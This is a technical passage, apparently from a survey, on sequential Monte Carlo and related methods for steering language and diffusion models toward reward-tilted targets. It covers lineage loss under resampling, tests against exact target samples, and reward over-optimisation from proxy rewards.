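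Tracking ancestry takes little memory. *Path storage in the particle filter* proves that storing the full family tree of a run with N particles and T steps takes on average at most T plus a constant times N log N entries, instead of T × N. When only the branching points matter, *Ancestry Tree Clustering for Particle Filter Diversity Maintenance* (2025) describes a pruned tree with at most 2N nodes.

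### Systematic resampling and Chopthin

Other resampling schemes lose fewer particles. Systematic resampling lays the normalised weights end to end along a line of length 1 and places N evenly spaced pointers on it, all shifted by the same random amount. Each particle is replaced by as many copies as there are pointers on its segment. A particle with a weight of at least 1/N always survives, so no particles are lost when the weights are equal.

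Lineages still merge when the weights are unequal. Brown, Johansen and colleagues (2020) prove in *Simple conditions for convergence of sequential Monte Carlo genealogies with applications* that systematic resampling and several related schemes lead to the same coalescent for large N, though the schemes differ in how fast lineages merge.

Chopthin, which Gandy and Lau published in 2016, does not make the weights equal. It computes a threshold a and treats each particle according to its weight w:

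- If w is below a, the particle survives with probability w/a, and a survivor's weight rises to a.
- If w lies between a and ηa/2, the particle stays as it is.
- If w is higher, the particle splits into copies that share its weight.

The constant η limits the ratio between the largest and smallest weight afterwards. The threshold is set so that N particles remain.

Four particles with weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have an ESS of 1.9, just below the common resampling threshold of N/2. The table uses η = 3 + √8, or about 5.8.

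| Scheme | Average copies of the heavy particle | Survival chance of each light particle | Average survivors | ESS afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multinomial | 2.8 | 34% | 2.0 | 4 |
| Systematic | 2.8 | 40% | 2.2 | 4 |
| Chopthin | 1.8 | 74% | 3.2 | at least 2 |

All three schemes preserve each particle's total weight on average, so they have the same target as N grows. Chopthin keeps more candidates by leaving some with low weights, so the final draw must use those weights.

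### Lineages in diffusion language models

In *Keep the Lineages Alive*, Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues (2026) counted lineages in the self-rewarding sampler of Luo and colleagues, which weights a text by the model's confidence in its tokens. They ran it with 16 particles on two diffusion language models, LLaDA-1.5 and Dream-7B. Each output had 256 tokens in eight blocks, and the sampler resampled at the end of a block if the ESS was below 8.

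With multinomial resampling on GSM8K, an average of 5.2 of the 16 lineages survived for LLaDA-1.5 and 1.1 for Dream-7B. A single round removed 9.1 particles for LLaDA-1.5 and 11.7 for Dream-7B, whereas equal weights would be expected to remove 5.7. Luo and colleagues used fewer particles, but these counts add to the doubts about their claim that the particles stay reasonably diverse.

Ahmadi and colleagues also prove that the number of surviving lineages cannot be determined from a single ESS value. The ESS depends only on the weights, and any set of N weights is compatible with any number of lineages from 1 to N. However, a record of the ESS before every round still gives a rough estimate of the loss through the 1/ESS clock.

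Their remedy, lineage-preserving SMC, combines Chopthin with a weight floor. A confidence weight is a product over many tokens, so some particles have almost no weight by the end of a block, and Chopthin alone would drop them too. The floor raises every weight to at least 1/N of the largest before Chopthin is applied. Neither change requires extra runs of the model.

The table compares multinomial resampling (left of each arrow) with the new method (right). Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one of the 16 particles is correct. Accuracy is the share for which a separate reward model picks a correct answer from the final population.

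| Model and benchmark | Surviving lineages | Distinct texts | Coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-1.5, MATH-500 | 2.7 → 7.0 | 6.9 → 10.5 | 54.2% → 63.6% | 49.0% → 52.4% |
| LLaDA-1.5, GSM8K | 5.2 → 10.0 | 7.8 → 11.3 | 90.8% → 94.2% | 88.2% → 90.5% |
| LLaDA-1.5, HumanEval | 3.0 → 7.8 | 2.5 → 6.0 | 50.0% → 59.8% | 48.2% → 56.1% |
| LLaDA-1.5, MBPP | 10.4 → 13.5 | 5.9 → 8.4 | 55.6% → 58.7% | 49.8% → 50.6% |
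| Dream-7B, MATH-500 | 1.6 → 5.4 | 3.5 → 7.7 | 44.2% → 58.8% | 41.8% → 46.8% |
| Dream-7B, GSM8K | 1.1 → 4.4 | 1.2 → 5.4 | 78.5% → 89.9% | 78.2% → 86.7% |
| Dream-7B, HumanEval | 1.3 → 4.7 | 3.1 → 8.1 | 49.4% → 75.0% | 48.8% → 67.1% |
| Dream-7B, MBPP | 1.9 → 5.9 | 5.0 → 9.6 | 62.2% → 70.8% | 59.8% → 62.0% |

Four further comparisons on mathematics used weights from a process reward model. Coverage rose by 1.8 to 5.0 points, but accuracy changed by between −1.0 and +1.2 points, and all four confidence intervals for the change in accuracy include zero. Across all twelve comparisons, the coverage gain is statistically clear in eleven and the accuracy gain in six.

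Both parts of the remedy contribute. On GSM8K with LLaDA-1.5, systematic resampling alone raised the number of surviving lineages from 5.2 to 6.2 but left coverage at 90.8%. Coverage rose to 92.9% with chopthin alone, 92.5% with the floor and multinomial resampling, and 94.2% with the full method.

Solutions that ended up correct often had low weights at intermediate steps. For problems with at least one correct final answer, Ahmadi and colleagues calculated how likely multinomial resampling would have been to drop the lineages that led to correct answers. On 87% of these problems with LLaDA-1.5 and 96% with Dream-7B, at least one such lineage had a more than 50% chance of being dropped in at least one round. These figures reflect only the most endangered correct lineage in its worst round, and even with equal weights, a lineage would have a 36% chance of being dropped in a given round.

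Coverage counts a correct particle even if its weight is tiny, so it can rise without making a particle drawn by weight more likely to be correct. When the sampler returned the text with the highest confidence, the new method was less accurate than multinomial resampling in nine of the twelve comparisons. On GSM8K with Dream-7B, its accuracy was 70.6%, compared with 77.6% for multinomial resampling. The extra lineages help only if the selection rule can identify a good answer with a low weight.

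The experiments also lack a comparison with best-of-16, which would apply the same selector to 16 independent outputs. Some of the gain may come from weaker selection during generation. On MATH-500 with LLaDA-1.5, accuracy kept rising as Ahmadi and colleagues raised the floor from 1/32 to 1/16 and then 1/8 of the largest weight. A floor above about 1/5.8 would stop resampling, because the ESS could no longer fall below N/2.

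### The bias from the weight floor

Chopthin leaves the target distribution unchanged, but the weight floor changes it. If one of 16 particles has a weight of 1 and the others each have a weight of 1/1,000, sampling in proportion to weight picks the heavy particle with probability 0.985. The floor raises the other weights to 1/16, which lowers that probability to 0.516.

This example is close to the worst case. Ahmadi and colleagues show that the floor can move at most (N − 1)/(2N − 1) of the total weight at the end of a block, or 48% with 16 particles. On GSM8K with LLaDA-1.5, 24% of particles were at the floor, but they held only 5.7% of the weight on average, so the floor moved no more than that. The 48% limit applies to a single block, but under confidence weighting a raised weight carries over into the next block, so the shifts can add up over eight blocks.

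If the weights are bounded, the bias shrinks as N grows, because the floor adds less than the largest weight to the total, a negligible share when there are many particles. With few particles, the floor can have a large effect. At N = 4, a floor of 1/4 keeps the ESS above 2.5, so the sampler never resamples and only selects once, at the end, using distorted weights. The default floor needs at least six particles to work as intended.

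In the comparisons with a process reward model, the sampler targets a different distribution. At the end of every block, it replaces each particle's weight with one based on the latest score, without dividing by the earlier score, so the scores from successive resamplings multiply instead of cancelling. Ahmadi and colleagues treat these comparisons only as a robustness check.

### Varied wording without varied lineages

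In *Discrete Diffusion Inference-Time Control with Nested Sequential Monte Carlo*, Yadala Chanchu, Abdulsamad and Naesseth (2026) found almost no loss of variety when they steered a small diffusion language model towards toxic text at β = 10 with eight particles. Their nested method generates several possible next steps for each particle and selects one according to weight. A "fully adapted" version resamples the particles before this selection, so copies of one particle can immediately take different steps.

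They measured variety with Distinct-n, the number of different n-word sequences divided by the total number of such sequences in the texts.

| Method | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 0.29 | 0.74 |
| Standard SMC | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| Nested SMC | 0.26 | 0.70 |
| Fully adapted nested SMC | 0.26 | 0.71 |

Yadala Chanchu and colleagues attribute the small differences to the randomness of the remaining denoising steps. After resampling, two copies of a half-finished text keep the words they already share but can fill in the hidden words differently. In a mathematical solution, the copies may share the approach and differ only in phrasing. Ahmadi and colleagues' counts show the same effect. With multinomial resampling on MATH-500, LLaDA-1.5 ended with 6.9 different texts from 2.7 lineages.

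The later the copies separate, the less they can differ. The toxicity experiments resampled at each of 50 steps. By the 1/ESS clock, eight equally weighted particles have their last common ancestor about 14 steps before the end. If the model reveals words at an even rate, all eight texts share the 72% of words revealed before that point. About half of their neighbouring word pairs then match, which would limit Distinct-2 for the eight texts to about 0.55.

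The reported value of 0.71 is higher, so it probably describes texts from different runs, which fits the experimental design of ten independent continuations for each of 15 prompts. Variety across independent runs can stay high even if every run ends with a single lineage, so the result does not conflict with Ahmadi and colleagues' counts. The small gap to best-of-N also does not prove that SMC loses variety, because toxic texts may use a narrower vocabulary than ordinary ones, and best-of-N rarely produced toxic text.

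Each measure of diversity has its own blind spot.

| Measure | What it counts | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving lineages | Initial particles that still have descendants | Separate lineages can produce the same text: LLaDA-1.5 on MBPP had 10.4 lineages but 5.9 texts |
| Distinct texts | Different final outputs in one run | Two texts count as different if they differ by one word |
| Coverage | Problems with at least one correct particle | The correct particle may have almost no weight |
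| Distinct-n | Different short word sequences in a set of texts | Pooling several runs can hide a collapse within each |

A lineage count also doesn't show when the particles separated. Sixteen particles with a common ancestor count as one lineage whether they separated after the first block or just before the end. The share of the output already fixed at their last common ancestor would distinguish the two cases.

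### One particle from each independent run

A user who needs several varied outputs can run SMC several times and keep one particle from each run. The outputs are independent, so lineage loss within a run cannot make them resemble one another. Millard et al. note that Trippe et al. and Dou and Song used this approach for diffusion models, usually with few particles per run.

Getting 16 independent outputs from 16-particle runs takes 16 runs, or 256 particles in total. A 16-particle run took Ahmadi and colleagues about two minutes per GSM8K problem, so 16 consecutive runs would take about half an hour.

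Repeating runs also does not correct the output distribution. Millard and colleagues describe the procedure as biased but effective in practice. In the two-outcome example, where the target gives reward 1 a probability of 0.60, a user with 64 particles could make 16 runs of four or one run of 64. An output has reward 1 with probability 0.039 if it comes from a run of four, however many runs there are, and 0.351 if it comes from a run of 64. Estimates of the target's probability of reward 1 have a root-mean-square error of 0.56 with one output from each of the 16 small runs and 0.45 with the weighted average from the large run. The large run is more accurate here even though its particles are not independent samples from the target.

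When estimating an average, it is better to keep every particle than only one per run. The weighted average over all the particles in a run has the same expected value as one particle drawn with probability proportional to its weight, and its variance is never higher. We can then judge the error from how much these averages differ between runs. Keeping one particle per run makes sense when the user needs independent outputs, such as four images to choose from, and each run has enough particles for its output distribution to be close to the target.

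## Do the samples match the target where the target is known?

A sampler's output distribution is hard to check against the target for two reasons. The target probability of a text depends on the normalizing constant Z, which nobody can compute for a real model. The sampler's own probability of returning that text is a sum over every run that could have produced it. Comparing how often each text appears in two large sets of samples doesn't help either, because when the texts are long, the sets may have none in common.

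Researchers compare the sampler's outputs with reference samples from the target using summaries such as the distribution of rewards. The total variation distance between the two reward distributions is a lower bound on the distance between the output distributions. Matching reward distributions don't prove that the output distributions match, because different outputs can have the same reward.

Rejection sampling can produce exact samples from the target to use as a reference. It draws complete outputs from the base model and keeps each one with probability exp(β(r(x) − r_max)), where r_max is the highest possible reward. Each kept output takes exp(β r_max)/Z draws on average, which is 60 in the two-outcome example.

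The number of draws that rejection sampling needs rises steeply with β. Suppose an image score has a maximum of 2 and is roughly normal under the base model, with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.3. One exact sample then takes about 60 draws at β = 3 and 36,000 at β = 10. Weighting a large pool of base-model outputs avoids rejecting any, but a pool of 8,192 would have an ESS of about 3,600 at β = 3 and about 1 at β = 10. Both kinds of reference work only for targets that plain draws from the base model already reach, where SMC is least useful.

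### Switching the prompt

Golowich and colleagues avoid this limit by choosing a target that a language model can sample directly. The base distribution is the model's output under one prompt, and the target is its output under another. The reward that connects them, at β = 1, is

r(x) = log M(x | target prompt) − log M(x | base prompt)

where M is the model's probability of the text. Multiplying the base probability by exp(r(x)) gives the target probability, so Z = 1. The exact value of a partial text is the ratio of its probabilities under the two prompts. The experimenter can therefore use perfect scores or spoil them by a controlled amount.

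The error is the absolute difference between SMC's outputs and exact target samples in the average log-probability of the token at each position, summed over all positions. It is computed under both the base prompt and the target prompt. An error of zero would not prove that the distributions agree. Even a perfect sampler would have a small positive error, because random variation creates differences at individual positions and their absolute values cannot cancel.

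One experiment isolates the effect of wrong scores. The base and target prompts are the same request for a short story, so the unsteered model is already exact. Each of 50 instances has scores that favour a different style, such as a news article. The scores multiply the true value by

(M(partial text | style prompt) / M(partial text | target prompt))^(2(1 − h/64))

after h of 64 tokens. The exponent falls from 2 at the start to 0 at the end, so the final score is correct. Halfway through, the exponent is 1, and the scores favour exactly the beginnings that the style prompt would produce.

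Golowich and colleagues ran SMC 200 times per instance with 32 particles and Qwen3-0.6B. The final error correlated at 0.81 with the KL divergence, halfway through generation, between the correct distribution of partial outputs and the one the scores favoured. In this experiment, correct scores would have made all weights equal and left the output distribution unchanged, so the errors that grew with the divergence come from misleading scores. The effect of these scores cancels as the number of particles goes to infinity, but 32 particles were too few to remove it.

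Another experiment uses exact scores and varies the distance between base and target, with 32 tokens and 32 particles. The theory predicts more error when the coverage constant is larger. That constant is enormous for real text and practically impossible to compute, so Golowich and colleagues use the KL divergence per token instead. Error rose clearly with this divergence in the original set of prompts and in four others.

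Part of that correlation comes from the measure itself. The discrepancy between unsteered outputs and the target is at least the sum of the KL divergences in both directions, so even a sampler that did no steering would show larger errors for more distant targets. The experiment shows that 32 particles leave a gap even with perfect scores, but not what fraction of the original gap they close.

Golowich and colleagues also varied N from 2 to 128 on 50 instances with misleading scores. SMC's error fell as N grew and was consistently lower than that of best-of-N and sequential importance sampling, which weights particles but never resamples during generation. Sequential importance sampling is the more informative comparison, since best-of-N is not designed to sample from the target. The result suggests that resampling brings the output closer to the target for the same computation. However,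 they write that N was too small for the output distribution to be close to the target, even in this simple setting, which is partly why they chose a weaker measure.

### Bounding Z from both sides

Every SMC run produces an estimate of Z, which offers a stricter test. The estimate is right on average, but its logarithm is too low on average because the logarithm is concave. Zhao and colleagues prove that this average shortfall is an upper bound on the KL divergence of the output distribution from the target. In the two-outcome example with four particles, log Z is 0.91 and the average log estimate is 0.14, so the divergence is at most 0.76. Its actual value is 0.74.

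This test needs the true log Z, which is 0 for prompt switching but unknown for most targets. Zhao and colleagues replace it with an upper bound, adapting bidirectional Monte Carlo, which Grosse and colleagues developed in 2015 and 2016. The user places one exact target sample among the particles and keeps it through every resampling. The log estimate from such runs is too high on average, so it provides the upper bound.

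To see why, let Q be the distribution of ordinary runs and P the distribution of runs with a planted sample. Planting makes a run more likely in proportion to its estimate Ẑ:

P(run) = Q(run) × Ẑ / Z

Taking logarithms and averaging under each distribution gives

(average log Ẑ under P) − log Z = KL(P‖Q)

log Z − (average log Ẑ under Q) = KL(Q‖P)

Adding the two equations cancels log Z and shows that the gap between the two averages equals the sum of the KL divergences between P and Q in both directions. If we pick one output from a run with probability proportional to its weight, that output follows the target under P and the sampler's output distribution under Q. This selection cannot increase either KL divergence, so the gap is also an upper bound on the sum of the KL divergences between the output distribution and the target in both directions.

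The table applies this to the two-outcome example with one-step weighting.

| N | Average log estimate, ordinary runs | Average log estimate, planted sample | Gap | Actual two-way KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.14 | 2.24 | 2.09 | 2.03 |
| 256 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

With four particles, the planted sample has reward 1 in 60% of runs, which reveals an outcome that nearly all ordinary runs miss. With 256 particles, the bound is about eight times the actual divergence because it includes all the randomness in a run, even variation that barely affects the returned output. A small gap is therefore good evidence that the sampler is accurate, but the sampler may still be accurate when the gap is moderate.

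Zhao and colleagues also use the two directions of the divergence to see how a sampler fails. If a target has two equally likely kinds of output and the sampler returns only one, the divergence of the output distribution from the target is just log 2, or about 0.69, while the divergence in the other direction is infinite. They apply this check to methods such as proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement-learning algorithm whose objective only mildly penalises missing some kinds of output.

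The method still needs exact target samples. Zhao and colleagues describe a way to get them when the reward is the log-probability of a label. Suppose the label is a four-star rating from a film-review classifier. The base model writes a review, and the classifier draws a rating at random from its predicted probabilities. If the rating is four stars, the review is an exact sample from the target. If four-star ratings come up once in a thousand reviews, getting one sample takes a thousand reviews on average. An arbitrary preference score has no label to draw, so the user has to go back to rejection sampling.

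Golowich and colleagues decided against this approach for their experiments. They point out that the one-sided version is only an upper bound, which may be loose, and that it applies only to SMC, so it cannot be used to rank SMC against other methods.

### Rejection sampling at every step

Madhow and colleagues compare SMC with a rejection sampler that accepts each proposed denoising step with probability V̂(new)/V_max, where V_max is the highest possible value. For rewards between 0 and 1 at β = 10, V_max is exp(10), or about 22,000. If every reachable state has a low value, the sampler rejects nearly every proposal.

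Their own method, Learnable Chernoff Baselines, replaces V_max with a ceiling that a network predicts from the current state. A state whose continuations have low values gets a low ceiling, so the sampler soon accepts one of them. The method's error comes from proposals whose value exceeds the ceiling, because their acceptance probability is capped at 1 and they are sampled too rarely relative to the others. The user chooses δ, the highest acceptable probability of exceeding the ceiling, and training uses Chernoff's inequality, a standard bound on tail probabilities, to set the ceiling high enough. A smaller δ gives more accurate samples but takes more proposals.

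The test used LLaDA and the three-sentence story task, with 32 tokens per output. A small network, trained on 5,000 unsteered runs, predicted the probability of each of the four possible rewards from a partial text. These probabilities give a value estimate at any β.

The table shows the share of perfect stories and the average number of proposals per story, with δ = 0.5. Unsteered LLaDA wrote 52% perfect stories with 32 proposals each and had an average reward of 0.766. We can use the 52% share and the average reward to estimate what the true reward-tilted distribution would give.

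| β | Perfect: true reward tilt | Perfect: rejection | Perfect: learned ceilings | Proposals: rejection | Proposals: learned ceilings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72–73% | 64% | 65% | 50 | 37 |
| 3.3 | 81–83% | 71% | 74% | 63 | 39 |
| 10 | 98% | 83% | 82% | 403 | 51 |

The learned ceilings reproduced the rejection sampler's results with far fewer proposals at β = 10. The theory does not explain this success, because its error bound exceeds 1 at δ = 0.5.

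The rejection sampler itself missed the true target. At β = 10 the shortfall is 15 percentage points, several times the statistical uncertainty, so the TV distance from the reward tilt is at least about 0.15. Errors in the learned values caused the miss, and because this sampler normalises every step separately, early errors never cancel. Madhow and colleagues bound the resulting TV distance, but at β = 10 their bound multiplies the total value error by about 11,000, even with the rewards centred on zero.

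The same problem appeared in the two-dimensional test, where the base model puts about 0.1% of its probability in the rewarded region. Rejection sampling used 69 proposals per step, and the learned ceilings used 5.5. Their results agreed, but both missed the true target because of errors in the values. Taking the best of three outputs from the faster sampler brought the samples close to the target.

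These results change how we should read the comparison in which Madhow and colleagues' own method came closer to the rejection sampler than SMC did. For each number of particles, they reported SMC at the resampling threshold that gave its reward histogram the smallest TV distance, which favours SMC. But the choice of reference works against SMC. SMC's intermediate scores cancel, so with many particles and an accurate score for finished stories, it would approach 98% perfect stories. The reference has 83%, so a result of 98% counts as an error of 15 points, the same as a result of 68%.

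Besides the small number of runs, two features of the design weaken the comparison. The histogram has only four bars, so it shows little about which stories the samplers write. Madhow and colleagues also draw uniformly from the final particles, which ignores any weight that has built up since the last resampling. With a low resampling threshold, this pulls the outputs towards the base model, and it may help explain why SMC needed frequent resampling, which reduces variety, to reach high rewards. The experiment is good evidence that their method imitates the rejection sampler with little compute, but it gives little information about how far SMC is from the reward-tilted target.

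### Separating reward error from sampling error

Steered samples can also miss the intended target because the reward is wrong. *Steered Not Stirred* (Sargood, Gallup and colleagues, 2026) measures this error separately. In its setting, the true reward takes too many resources to evaluate during generation, so the sampler uses a learned combination of rewards that are easier to evaluate.

They estimate the reward error without steering anything. They take a pool of base-model outputs, weight it once by the true reward and once by the substitute, and compute the KL divergence between the two sets of weights. For a weak tilt this divergence is approximately

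(β²/2) × variance of (true reward − substitute reward)

If the substitute reward's error has a standard deviation of 0.5, the divergence at β = 1 is about 0.125. Comparing the steered outputs with the pool weighted by the true reward gives the total error. If the total error is large but the reward error is small, this suggests that most of the error comes from the sampler.

For images, they drew 8,192 unsteered samples for each of 19 pairs of an image class and a text prompt. They scaled the true reward to a standard deviation of 1 within each pair and set β = 1. The ESS of the weighted pool ranged from about 4,000 for a fire engine on a busy street to 1 for a golden retriever running on a beach. Since the rewards had the same spread in every pair, the difference comes from the tail, where a few dog pictures scored many standard deviations above the rest. The main comparison keeps only the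 seven pairs with an ESS above 1,000, which makes the reference reliable but removes the targets that are hardest to sample.

On these seven pairs, a more accurate reward did not always give better samples. When Sargood and colleagues raised the number of images with true-reward labels from 32 to 256, the reward error fell from 0.466 to 0.415. But the gap between the steered images' average reward and the target's grew from 1.27 to 2.72, because steering overshot the target on several pairs. The distance between image features also rose slightly. The steering method follows the gradient of the reward and has no particles, so these figures do not measure SMC's error.

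Their language experiment includes a direct test of one-step weighting. A flow-based language model wrote texts of 128 tokens, and the true reward was higher for text that was more predictable under a separate language model. The reference pool had 2,048 texts and an ESS of 1,155. The table gives the Wasserstein distance between each method's rewards and the target's, which is the average amount by which rewards would have to move for the two distributions to match. Distances are in standard deviations of the reward, and the unsteered model's is 0.79.

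| Method | 8 draws | 64 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 0.48 | 1.10 |
| Soft best-of-n | 0.16 | 0.09 |

Both methods used the true reward. Soft best-of-n came close to the target's reward distribution with eight draws and closer with 64. This fits the theory that a handful of draws is enough for a small error when the tilt is one standard deviation. Best-of-64 overshot so far that it was further from the target than the unsteered model. The test covers only the rewards. Only about 140 of the 256 outputs from soft best-of-n were distinct, so the candidate sets must have overlapped, and the outputs' distance from the target in text features was about ten times that of the unsteered model.

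Sargood and colleagues compare a multi-step particle method with a known target only in two dimensions. They use a broad Gaussian as the base distribution, a reward with three bumps, and β = 1, and they draw the reference samples by rejection sampling. All four samplers use a reward learned from rankings.

| Sampler | Wasserstein distance | KL divergence | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feynman-Kac steering (particles) | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
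| Flow map reward guidance | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Meta Flow Map steering | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Itô map steering | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.48 |

The particle method has the smallest Wasserstein distance but only the third-smallest KL divergence, so the ranking depends on the measure. Its settings were fixed, while the other three methods used whichever strength gave the lowest KL divergence, which partly explains their advantage on that measure. The distances also include the error in the learned reward. Even so, particle steering was competitive on this easy target. On the ring target of Sabour and colleagues, it failed even with 10,000 particles because the look-ahead scores were poor.

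### Untested tilts and models

The experiments match the theory on three points. A single weighting step works with few draws when the tilt is mild. Resampling brings the output closer to a distant target than weighting alone. When the scores are misleading or the target is distant, sampling with 32 particles still leaves a measurable error.

| Test | Model | Output length | Tilt | Particles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
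| Prompt switching | Qwen3-0.6B | 32–64 tokens | Ratio of two prompts, β = 1 | 2–128 |
| Three-sentence story | LLaDA, 8 billion parameters | 32 tokens | β = 10, four reward levels | Many settings, five runs each |
| Soft best-of-n | Flow-based language model | 128 tokens | One standard deviation | 8 and 64, one selection |

None of these tests compares multi-step SMC with exact samples from a distribution tilted by a learned preference score. There is no such test for the four-particle image steering of Singhal and colleagues at β = 10, or for mathematical solutions of thousands of tokens under a process reward model. The largest model in the table has eight billion parameters, and the reference for that test was inaccurate.

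Experimenters could close some of these gaps with a feasible amount of computation. With the image score described above, drawing 1,000 exact samples at β = 3 would require generating about 60,000 images. An experimenter could then run a four-particle sampler 1,000 times, keep one image from each run and compare the two sets. At β = 10, drawing 1,000 exact samples would require 36 million images. Prompt switching extends more easily to strong tilts, larger models and longer texts, because exact target samples take no more computation than ordinary generation. Experimenters could also make the scores imitate the errors of a real process reward model, such as its overconfidence in the first lines of a solution.

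## Does faithful sampling prevent reward exploitation?

Steering can raise the measured reward while making the outputs worse. Researchers call this reward hacking or over-optimisation. It happens because the reward used for steering is only a proxy for the true reward, the quality people want.

Reward exploitation can come from the target distribution or from the sampler. If the target favours outputs that the reward model overrates, an exact sampler will favour them too. Better sampling therefore reduces exploitation only when the sampler being replaced favours high-reward outputs more strongly than the target does.

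### The winner's curse

Suppose four answers are equally good, and the proxy adds an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 to each score. The highest score then exceeds the true quality by 1.03 on average. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

If answer quality also varies, with the same standard deviation of 1 as the error, best-of-4 returns an answer with an average score of 1.46 and an average quality of 0.73. For best-of-64, the averages are 3.3 and 1.7. Half of the apparent gain is error, but quality still rises. Under the exact tilted target, quality and error both have a mean of β, so stronger tilts also keep giving better answers.

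Noise of this kind makes the proxy overstate the benefit of steering, but it doesn't make steering harmful. Quality falls only if the highest-scoring outputs are worse than those just below them.

### A target that favours the flaw

Suppose a model gives an ordinary answer 90% of the time, a good answer 9% of the time and a flawed answer 1% of the time. Their proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 2, respectively. The true reward is 1 for the good answer and 0 for the others, so the average true reward equals the share of good answers. The table shows the exact target distribution.

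| β | Ordinary | Good | Flawed | Average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| 2.25 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 1.46 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 1.94 |

As β increases, the proxy reward keeps rising, while the true reward peaks at β = 2.25 and then collapses. At β = 5, a perfect sampler returns the flawed answer 94% of the time.

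Real reward models show the same pattern. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) steered three small language models on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, using four reward models as proxies and checking the answers for correctness. As the number of draws increased from 1 to 1,024, accuracy under soft best-of-n typically rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. Soft best-of-n approaches the tilted target as the number of draws grows, so the decline suggests a problem with the target rather than with how accurately it was sampled.

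### The hacking threshold

Khalaf and colleagues define the hacking threshold as the tilt strength or number of draws beyond which the true reward falls while the proxy reward and the KL divergence from the base model keep rising. For an exact tilt, the derivative of the average true reward with respect to β equals the covariance of the true and proxy rewards under the target. The threshold is therefore the point where this covariance reaches zero and a higher proxy score stops predicting a better output. In the three-answer example, this happens at β = 2.25.

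They also present a theorem that, for any bounded true reward, the average true reward either moves in one direction or has a single turning point. This does not hold for every bounded reward. Suppose the true reward is 1 for outputs ranked between the 50th and 90th percentiles by the proxy and for the top 0.1%, and 0 for all others. The average true reward under best-of-N then rises from 0.40 with one draw to 0.61 with three, falls to 0.07 with 30, and rises again to 0.63 with 1,000. The conclusion holds for best-of-N if the true reward has only one peak when plotted against the proxy's ranking. Without that condition, a search that stops at the first decline may miss a later rise.

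HedgeTune, their method for finding the threshold, needs a calibration set of outputs with both proxy and true scores. It replaces the proxy scores with ranks between 0 and 1, then solves for the setting where the slope of the average true reward is zero. The true scores may come from a judge that takes too much computation to use during generation.

They tune best-of-N, soft best-of-n and their own best-of-Poisson in this way. Best-of-Poisson draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-N with that many samples. When the proxy rewards are uniformly distributed, best-of-Poisson's KL divergence from the base model is at most 0.007 higher than that of the exact tilt with the same average reward. With ten samples on average, it matches a tilt of about β = 10.

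A small number of draws is enough because a uniform reward has no rare, extreme values. At β = 10, no output is more than about ten times as probable under the target as under the base model. Converting raw scores to ranks makes the reward uniform, but it also changes the target, because an output with an exceptional score counts as only one rank better than the next. Best-of-Poisson therefore samples almost exactly from the distribution tilted by ranks, not the one tilted by raw scores.

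Khalaf and colleagues first tested hedging with an artificial flaw in the proxy reward. They generated 60,000 responses to one summarisation prompt with Pythia-1.4B, a small language model, and set the true reward equal to the proxy except among the top-scoring responses, where they reversed the relationship. When they reversed only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with a tuned β achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n at around 50 draws or more.

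In a more realistic test, AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences, stood in for the true reward. The proxies were much smaller 44-million-parameter models trained on 10,000 to 80,000 of AlpacaRM's preferences, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong. They scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. When the true reward rose and then fell, a tuned β kept it at its peak. When the proxy disagreed with the true reward throughout, the best setting was β = 0, which leaves the model unsteered. The tuning is only as reliable as the source of the true scores, and a single threshold for all prompts can be too high for some.

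### Samplers that are greedier than their target

*Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) shows that a common form of diffusion steering over-optimises even when the reward has no flaw. Guidance moves each denoising step along the gradient of log V, where V is the value function. In practice, samplers estimate V from a few simulated endings. With a single ending, the estimate of log V is log exp(βr) = βr, so the sampler follows the average gradient of the reward and does not account for how uncertain the ending is.

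The error has an exact formula when the base model is a normal distribution with variance σ² and the reward is minus the squared distance from some best point. At βσ² = 1, the target's mean lies two-thirds of the way from the base mean to the best point, and its variance is σ²/3. Guidance from single endings moves the mean 108% of the way, past the best point, and shrinks the variance to 0.14σ². Using more endings helps slowly, because with k endings the outputs move away from the single-ending result by at most a constant times √(log k).

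Guidance can also favor high-reward samples less than the target does. Suppose the base model has two equally likely, well-separated clusters, and the reward is constant within each cluster but much higher in one. The target puts nearly all its probability on the better cluster, but guidance samples from it only half the time because the reward has no gradient within either cluster.

Dandapanthula and Boffi rewarded blueness in images from FLUX.1, a text-to-image model with 12 billion parameters. Ordinary guidance produced a flat blue picture without the artist and candles that the prompt asked for. They then weakened the guidance early in the run, using a formula that is exact for normal distributions with equal variance in every direction. The image was still very blue but included the artist and candles. This suggests that the sampler caused part of the exploitation, but doesn't prove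 it, because they had no exact samples from the FLUX.1 target and a generally weaker tilt could also have kept the artist.

SMC can correct errors in guidance through its weights, if it has enough particles. Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Test-time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-optimization*, combine the two in a method called Diffusion Alignment as Sampling (DAS). Its intermediate targets are tempered, which means that they apply only part of the tilt:

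p_t(x_t) exp(λ_t β r̂(x_t))

Here p_t is the base model's distribution of noisy states at that step, and r̂ is the reward of the predicted clean image. The fraction λ_t rises from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, so the early predictions, which are the least reliable, have little influence. After k steps λ_t is (1 + γ)^k − 1, capped at 1. With γ = 0.008, it is 0.43 after 45 steps and reaches 1 after about 90. λ_t also scales the gradient that guides each step. Tempering leaves the final target unchanged, and since λ_t starts at 0, no factor from the starting noise is left over.

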